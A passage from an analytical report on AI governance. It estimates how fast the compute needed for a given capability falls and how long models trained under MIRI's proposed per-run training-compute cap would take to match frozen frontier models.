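The example assumes that nobody checks the work along the way. But a scientist can catch a bad step and repeat it, and many laboratories use protein or weather models with ordinary software and no agent. The owners of the frozen agents could also train them further within the post-training limit, for instance to use laboratory tools more reliably.

Frozen agents would have no information about scientific models released after their own training, so users would have to give them descriptions of what each new model can do and where it fails. Cai and colleagues already want developers to publish such descriptions in a standard form, because neither agents nor researchers can easily determine when a model's output is reliable.

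Some developers feed a biology model's internal representation of a protein or cell directly into a language model. The draft's limit on modifications would apply to training an older language model to read that input, but the limit is probably high enough for most such projects.

The dependence also makes new scientific models more valuable in one respect. If all training stopped, the frozen agents would be limited to the scientific models that existed when the pause began. Each better protein or weather model trained under the cap would give all those agents a better tool, without anyone having to train a new agent.

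## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A compute cap limits the number of operations in a training run, but developers keep getting more out of each operation through better methods, better data and distillation. Each year, these gains divide the compute needed to match an existing capability by a factor called the catch-up rate. A reasonable best guess for this rate is 10, so a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24 a year later. The evidence is poor, though, and a true rate of 3 or 40 wouldn't be very surprising.

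People often confuse the catch-up rate with the efficiency gain available to whoever trains the largest models. Researchers can measure the catch-up rate by looking up when a model first reached some score and how little compute later models needed to match it. To measure the gain at the frontier, they would need to know how much compute it would have taken to train this year's best model with last year's methods. Nobody does that training run, so they have to extrapolate from smaller models.

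*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it covers. The compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell much further in the same period, by a factor of up to 8,000, because some developers also had much better techniques of their own. Progress at the frontier came mainly from larger training runs.

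Developers below a cap would be trying to match models that already exist, so the catch-up rate matters more to them. The estimates all come from years when the frontier was still advancing, and the rate might not hold under a cap.

### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

For a long time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that developers needed half as much pre-training compute to match a given result after 8.4 months, though the true halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)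 still cites the study, for a range of two- to sixfold. But the study leaves out post-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's treaty, got a much higher number for 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and used a simple method:

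1. Choose a score, such as 30, and list every model that reached it, in order of release.
2. Keep the first model, and after that only those that took less training compute than every model before them.
3. Plot the logarithm of each remaining model's compute against its release date and draw the best-fitting straight line.

If the line falls by *s* powers of ten a year, the catch-up rate is 10^*s*. Thirty-one models scored at least 30, and five of them stayed on the list after the second step. Their line fell by 1.22 powers of ten a year, and 10^1.22 is about 17. Scher repeated this for other scores:

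| Index score | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Annual fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6-fold |

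The median is 16-fold. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes, giving no weight to the last three rows, and got 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Scher doesn't expect a fall that large. After also considering other research, MIRI expects a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Two Alibaba models make the result easier to believe. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Scher's estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better on the benchmarks. That is an 11-fold fall in training compute, equivalent to about 47-fold a year.

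### Other estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method a little earlier in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then drew lines through models trained with progressively less compute within narrow bands of that scale. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

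Their main estimate is closer to the gain at the frontier. It assumes that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* in this way:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods and data. Each of Meta's first three generations of Llama models used one training recipe at several sizes, so comparing the sizes isolates the effect of compute. These comparisons gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of improvements in methods and data therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

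That figure depends on only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone implies 4-fold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured capability by the length of task a model can complete, and got about 3.5-fold by comparing Llama 3.1 with Qwen 2.5.

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed this research, including two studies of which Ho was the first author. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a personal judgement rather than a new measurement, and Ho suggested it could easily change. Ho tried to include post-training, which the older figure leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the institute's work on the subject up to September 2026, has no newer measurement.

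| Estimate | Central value per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models of 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with later data) |
| MIRI, lines through the cheapest models of 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 across scores |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, lines through the cheapest models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 across bands |
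| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Over two years, the lower rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 9 and the higher one by a factor of 3,600.

### Why the estimates disagree

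**Few models have known compute.** Each of Scher's lines has between two and eight models, and some cover less than nine months, so the annual rate is partly an extrapolation. The median is 13-fold with only the most reliable compute estimates and 70-fold with all of them.

Errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out, because the method selects the model that appears to have used the least compute. An underestimate can therefore set the trend line, while an overestimate is usually excluded. An early version of Scher's analysis put the fall at about 200-fold because of a couple of wrong entries.

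**A single model can greatly inflate the estimated rate of decline.** The 30,000-fold figure arose partly because xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. The drop reflects how much compute xAI had used, rather than a tenfold improvement in training methods within a week. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

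Ho and colleagues give an even stranger example. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Extreme values like this distort averages more than medians, so the medians deserve more trust.

**Developers tune models to benchmarks.** If a small new model matches a large old one on the tests but not in ordinary use, the measured fall in compute is too large. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is not a statistically significant difference and is small compared with the frontier's rise of 0.55 units a year. This is reassuring for models in general, but less so for open-weight models, which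 lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones.

**Newer models often do more reasoning at inference.** Training compute doesn't include this, so part of what looks like cheaper training is a shift of cost from the developer to the user. In the Alibaba comparison, the newer model used a tenth of the training compute but produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimated that, at a reasonable price, the newer model cost about $38 to test and the older one $3.40. Better training also contributed, since the two base models were about equally good before any reasoning was added.

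**Distilled models seem to need little training compute because the count leaves out the compute used to train their teachers.** Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, although including them changed the result only slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold. Public information is often not enough to tell which models are distilled.

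Scher included distilled models in the analysis, reasoning that developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. Under a cap, including them seems right only if the rules don't count the teacher model's compute.

Comparisons over longer periods usually give lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. From this, Epoch AI derives a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which matches it for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, and cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps a factor of six. Catch-up may have sped up recently, or noise and tuning may have inflated the recent estimates. There isn't enough data to tell how much each contributes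 to the difference.

Ho also doubts that high rates can be extended over many years. At 10-fold a year, training would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from methods that help more as training runs get larger.

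### The argument over 60-fold

A commenter on Scher's post argued that the result was largely due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The commenter said their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training, so later models could match them with unusually little compute. It would be better to give separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither.

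Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of what was in effect one model, since Grok 3 probably accounted for nearly all of the change. Scher had also tested the lines by removing one model at a time. For a score of 10, whose line has only three models, the annual fall then ranged from 1.2-fold to 10 million-fold. Most of the other lines varied much less.

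The critic had other reasons to think the numbers too high, including benchmark tuning and reasoning costs, but agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. To find out how much they disagreed, both forecast the least training compute a model would need to score 65 on the index a year after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That model, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

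| | Central forecast | Implied fall | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| The critic | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13-fold | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

These are close. Scher said 13-fold also seemed quite likely. The critic added that the forecast was about benchmark scores and that the true catch-up rate was probably lower.

The deadline has passed, but nobody can settle the forecast as written because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so a score of 65 no longer means what it did in 2025.

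Alibaba's small mixture-of-experts models are good candidates for matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with less compute, and one of them, Qwen3.6 35B A3B, allows a rough check. It has 3 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did some earlier Qwen models, pre-training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's total. If the two models are also equally capable, the compute needed fell at least sixfold in the year, and some other model may have needed even less. A sixfold fall would be inside both forecasters' intervals but slower than both central forecasts. The intervals are so wide that even a fourfold fall would have counted as a success for both forecasters.

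### Falling prices

The price of using AI at a given level of capability is also falling fast. It is easier to measure than training compute because companies publish their prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

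The price of some capabilities has fallen much faster than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at about 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year.

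The 13-fold figure doesn't confirm a catch-up rate of about 10, because it measures prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or competition squeezes profits. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's token use by its price and found that the cost of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they then looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3-fold a year from better algorithms and data.

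Rates varied widely around the overall figure. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Earlier work by Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the capability, but it used the price per token, which overstates the saving when newer models use more tokens to answer the same question. The price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers made them larger and had them reason for longer.

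*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the 3-fold figure for use as agreeing with the old 3-fold figure for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence, and that use gets cheaper mostly because developers distill ever-better large models into small ones. A commenter objected that distillation should give a one-off gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. The reply was that a better teacher lets developers reach the same score with a smaller student, so the price of reaching that score keeps falling. This seems right, and it means that some of the fall in prices has depended on someone training better large models.

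Prices can even fall because developers use more training compute. A small model trained on far more text than usual can match a larger one and is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold saving at inference takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. A cap would limit how much developers could save this way.

Cheaper chips and competition would lower the price of the frozen models even without new training, so the full 13-fold fall overstates the benefit of training below the cap. The 3-fold estimate from open-weight models is a better starting point, but it also includes some improvements in the software for running models, which people could apply to the old models.

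## Would efficiency keep improving if no one could train above the cap?

Training efficiency would probably keep improving under a cap, though more slowly than past catch-up rates suggest. Researchers have discovered most of their better training methods with fairly small experiments, and they could keep doing so. But a few methods account for most of the past gains, and the gains from those methods grew as developers trained with more compute, which a cap would prevent. Distillation would help until small models had learned most of what they could from the frozen frontier models.

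### The cost of discovering a better method

To find out how much compute it takes to invent better methods, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who works at MIRI, went back to the original papers and added up the compute for every model in their experiments. About half of the innovations needed no more than OpenAI had spent on training GPT-2. None of them reached 10^24 FLOP, as a count of the full list shows:

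| Total compute in the published experiments (FLOP) | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9 | Ways to split training across many chips |
| Up to 10^22 | 15 | The Transformer design; the AdamW optimizer |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 5 | Llama 3's scaling laws; training models to fill gaps in text |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 7 | DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design; training models to predict several tokens at once |

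MIRI's cap applies to each run separately, so it would have allowed all of these experiments, although inspectors would have had to approve the larger runs.

But innovations are taking more compute to develop. Excluding those that needed almost none, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and five of the seven that used the most date from 2024. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Researchers could spread that amount over many legal runs, but they couldn't test a method whose value shows only in a single run above the cap.

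Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. Companies also spend compute on ideas that fail and on larger tests before they trust a new method in an expensive run. Barnett's list also leaves out post-training and whatever closed companies have kept secret. But researchers with less compute would probably run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner. A cap would also make some of this research less necessary, since a quarter of the list consists of ways to train across many chips.

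### Why a few improvements account for most of the gain

Barnett's count gives the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, the same weight as a faster way to pass data between chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much compute the improvements saved. The researchers started with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

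Most components made little difference. A newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) made training 1.67 times more efficient, and a better way to represent word order made it 1.44 times more efficient. The gains also overlapped, so four changes that should have given a 3.55-fold gain based on their separate results gave only 1.33-fold together. Even with the switch from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to the Transformer, the total gain at this scale was under tenfold.

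The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, a tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's avoidable prediction error by about 19%, compared with 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, they estimated that the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as the Transformer.

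Another scale-dependent improvement came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. Under a recipe from 2020, a developer with ten times more compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times more text. The "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 increases both by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. The recipes perform similarly in small runs, but at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP the newer one is 3.7 times more efficient. All the other changes in the reconstruction add a factor of 2.6:

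352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On this measure, the two scale-dependent changes, with a combined gain of 352 × 3.7, account for 88% of the total.

The same figures give a rough idea of progress at constant compute. A developer who always trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have got one very large efficiency gain from the Transformer. Later changes would have multiplied efficiency by 3.7 × 2.6, or about ten, over the six years to 2023, which is roughly 1.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach and colleagues for a similar contrast, with efficiency rising 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

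These results are compatible with Barnett's. The original Transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP and the Chinchilla experiments about 10^23, so researchers could have made both discoveries under a 10^24 cap. Since 10^24 FLOP is far above the 2023 level in the reconstruction, developers below the cap would keep a large benefit from both changes, but the cap would stop that benefit from growing.

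A cap could also make some good ideas easy to overlook. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, which had memory to spare, so it didn't look important until models grew. But 10^24 FLOP is enough to reveal many such ideas. Josephson argues that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations worked best at scale, and according to Barnett's list, DeepSeek developed two of them, its mixture-of-experts design and its compressed form of attention, with less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP each.

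### How far to trust the small experiments

The case for scale dependence rests on a long extrapolation. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper used experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to estimate gains at 10^23, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. The revised version estimates gains only up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but its largest Transformer had just 29 million parameters. The estimated total gain is about 3,400-fold, but it ranges from 485-fold to 36,000-fold if the gap between the two trend lines changes by up to 25% in either direction. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range.

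Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may understate scale dependence. They treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, while one other study puts the gain at sevenfold for 10^22 FLOP, another puts it at 20-fold for 10^20, and both find that it grows with compute. Reinforcement learning may also work better at scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would hold back AI more than MIRI expected when it assumed that the compute needed would fall threefold each year. That would reassure people who worry about dangerous models, but it would also mean less benefit from the training that remained legal.

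Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that progress does not depend on scale alone. Better data probably explains this improvement more easily than scale does. The experiments also leave out post-training, the source of many recent gains. The rate of 1.5-fold a year is therefore a better guide to the slow improvement of pre-training algorithms than to all the progress developers could make below a cap.

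### A cap on each run or a limit on total compute

Developers use compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker separate the two in the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time. If g is a yearly growth rate, expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, their model amounts to:

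g(task length) = 0.454 × [g(training compute) + g(efficiency)]

g(efficiency) = r × g(experimental compute)

One estimate for OpenAI puts r, the return to research, at about 0.95. A developer who has reached a per-run cap can't keep increasing training compute, but can still increase experimental compute by running more separate experiments below the cap.

This calculation combines Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 3.5-fold yearly rise in efficiency with the 4.1-fold yearly rise in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues use. Neither paper contains the calculation itself. Before a cap, the sum in brackets is ln 4.1 + ln 3.5, or 1.41 + 1.25 = 2.66. Under the cap it is 1.25, so capability would grow at about 47% of its former rate. Task length, which has doubled roughly every 7 months, would then double roughly every 15.

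The calculation assumes that efficiency would still improve 3.5-fold a year if training compute stayed constant. If it improved only 1.5-fold a year, capability would grow at 15% of its former rate and task length would take almost four years to double.

A limit on total compute would be much more restrictive, because it would hold back the experiments too. Barnett's options for imposing one include a monthly allowance of 10^21 FLOP for each organisation and a limit on the chips it may own. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, progress then fades because new ideas get harder to find and researchers have no extra compute to look for them. In a simple version of the model, a fixed amount of experimental compute adds the same amount of efficiency each year. Starting from a pace of 3.5-fold a year, efficiency would be about 7 times its original level after five years, compared with 525 times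 if that pace had continued.

More researchers could make up for some of the missing compute. An appendix to the paper adds staff to the model, using figures that give them about two-thirds of the weight in research. If experimental compute stayed constant but staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, efficiency would still rise about 35% a year.

MIRI's cap would still allow many experiments. In a month, the largest data centre of 2025 could have completed about 400 runs at the 10^24 FLOP limit. Most research compute already goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Some of those experiments probably exceeded the cap, but a company could replace them with many smaller ones.

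Companies might not want to keep expanding their experimental compute, however, even if the law allowed it. They pay for experiments because they expect to sell better models, and a small model that only matched a frozen one at lower cost might not earn enough to justify the expense. They could make more money by using the chips to serve customers. If experimental compute stopped growing, the 47% figure would be too optimistic.

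### Would researchers adapt to small runs?

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how progress could stop altogether at constant training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose *T* is fixed at 10. As *A* rises from 2 to 10, capability rises from 20 to 100. Once *A* reaches 10, better algorithms make no difference until someone trains with more compute. Real progress wouldn't stop so suddenly, but if most new methods needed more compute to be useful, the result would be similar.

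Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt that this would happen. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because companies were building larger and larger models. If everyone expected training compute to stay constant for years, researchers would look for methods that made better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The past rate of progress at small scale would then underestimate the future rate, because many of the best-funded researchers had been working on methods for large runs.

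Companies with little compute offer some evidence that efficiency would keep improving. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that scarcity encourages them to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and credits DeepSeek with several useful innovations. But many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute. We can't tell from this whether those companies succeeded because they could run larger experiments or because they could hire better researchers. In a pause, the researchers would still be there, and they would mainly have small models left to train from scratch.

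Developers below the cap could also learn methods that frontier companies had already discovered. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. This copying could produce rapid improvement early in a pause, but the improvement would slow as fewer secrets remained.

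### Distillation from a frozen teacher

Distillation takes much less compute than pre-training. Epoch AI reports that developers can distill DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens. Generating that much text takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student model on it once takes another 8 × 10^20. The total is about a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP cap.

DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

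| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher on MATH but was more than 20 points behind on the other two tests. It is probably the largest in the table that would fit under a 10^24 FLOP cap. If Alibaba trained every size of Qwen2.5 on the same amount of text, scaling down Scher's estimate for the 72-billion-parameter model gives about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the 7-billion model and 1.7 × 10^24 for the 14-billion one.

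Small models can do better than these students. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also fits under the cap, later did about as well as R1 itself on the science questions.

Epoch AI judges that distillation lets a developer come close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini in only 56% of comparisons, although GPT-5 mini does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Distillation can save much more compute when the goal is a single narrow skill.

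A pause would limit these savings because the teacher models would stop improving. Developers could only get more out of the existing ones, for example by collecting examples on more subjects. They have already done much of this in training today's small models, so part of the several-fold saving would come before the pause. The newest teacher models would offer the largest further savings, since developers would have had the least time to use them.

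A student can still surpass its teacher at some tasks. A developer can have the teacher attempt a hard problem a hundred times, use software to find the correct answers, and train the student only on those. The student can then improve further through reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI considers necessary for broad reasoning ability. Both steps depend on answers that software can check.

Developers could also lose access to the closed frontier models they use as teachers. The owners of these models can limit who uses them, and Anthropic has already accused three Chinese companies of distilling from Claude. In a pause, a closed model would be harder to replace, so its owner would have a stronger reason to stop competitors from copying it. Developers could still learn from the best open-weight models, but those are several months behind the frontier.

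### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues tested algorithms but not training data, which may matter more. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the measured improvement comes from better data. Developers once trained on web pages with little filtering, but they now select text much more carefully and add synthetic examples of the tasks they want a model to do.

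Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea in small training runs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newest text made training 12 times more efficient than the oldest, while the newest recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient. The gains partly overlapped, so changing both improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

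Patel and Han's rate is far below the 16- to 60-fold catch-up rate that MIRI measured, which also reflects post-training and distillation. It is close to the 1.5-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things, since Patel and Han got most of their gain from data. If algorithms and data both kept improving at the cap, the combined rate could be somewhat above 1.5-fold a year.

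Better data may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little room to store useless text, while a large one can absorb it without much harm. This would favour developers below a cap. But even a 10^24 FLOP run is 100,000 times larger than Patel and Han's experiments, so careful filtering might matter less at that scale than their results suggest. They also measured ability with fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, which may undervalue text that teaches coding or specialist knowledge.

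Filtering can't keep delivering gains at the same rate forever, because most of the text collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, which contains a limited amount of good text. New data offers more room for improvement. Companies already pay experts to write examples and programmers to build practice tasks, and a compute cap wouldn't stop them. A developer with a fixed number of training tokens could keep replacing the least useful ones with better material, though paying people to write it costs much more than filtering web pages.

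### AI systems as researchers

Frozen models could do some of this research themselves. According to Patel and Han, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that many past improvements in data are the kind an AI system could find by trial and error. It could filter the text in hundreds of ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that works best. All of those runs could stay far below the cap. AI systems already help with the programming involved. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

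The gains from such searches may run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements very cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This is one narrow task, and newer agents may do better, but it is close to the work researchers would do under a cap.

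Normally, better AI models help researchers build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this process would speed up without more compute or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9% at most, though they think the figure is rising. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a data shortage would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

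A cap would interrupt the process at a different point. The best AI researchers available would be the frozen frontier models, and new models trained below the cap would at first be worse at research. Developers could run more copies of the frozen models, especially on chips no longer needed for large training runs, and could fine-tune them for research within the post-training limit. But new models wouldn't provide better AI researchers until one of them surpassed the frozen models.

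## Would models below the cap catch up with the frozen frontier?

A rough date for catching up depends on three numbers: the training compute of the best frozen model, the cap, and the yearly gain in training efficiency. If developers below the cap get *g* times as much out of each operation every year, then:

years to match = log(frontier compute ÷ cap) ÷ log(g)

Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's cap. If efficiency tripled every year, developers below the cap would make up that difference in 5.7 years. It would take them 2.7 years if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, and about 15 years if it grew 1.5-fold.

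Newer estimates of the frontier are higher. OpenAI used just under 10^27 calculations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: AI Loops 101*. In the forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

But according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released this year took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Nesov replied that Mythos and Fable could still have used more. The table therefore covers a range of frontiers. Its figures were calculated for this report from these estimates and are not published forecasts.

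| Cap (FLOP) | Frontier (FLOP) | Years at 1.5-fold a year | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10^26 | 11 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 | 15 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 10^24 | 10^27 | 17 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 10^25 | 10^26 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10^25 | 10^27 | 11 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10^26 | 10^27 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

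The wait depends much more on the yearly rate than on the frontier's exact compute. Doubling the frontier's compute adds about seven months at the 3-fold rate, while raising the rate from 3-fold to 10-fold cuts the wait by more than half. The 10-fold column uses the recent catch-up rate, from years when the frontier was still advancing. The 1.5-fold column is closer to what small experiments suggest for pre-training at a constant scale.

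Under some proposals, models below the cap would have no gap to close. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that set a hard cap. One is MIRI's, another sets the cap at 10^25, and the other two set it at 10^27, which would allow a new model about as large as GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the formula could go wrong

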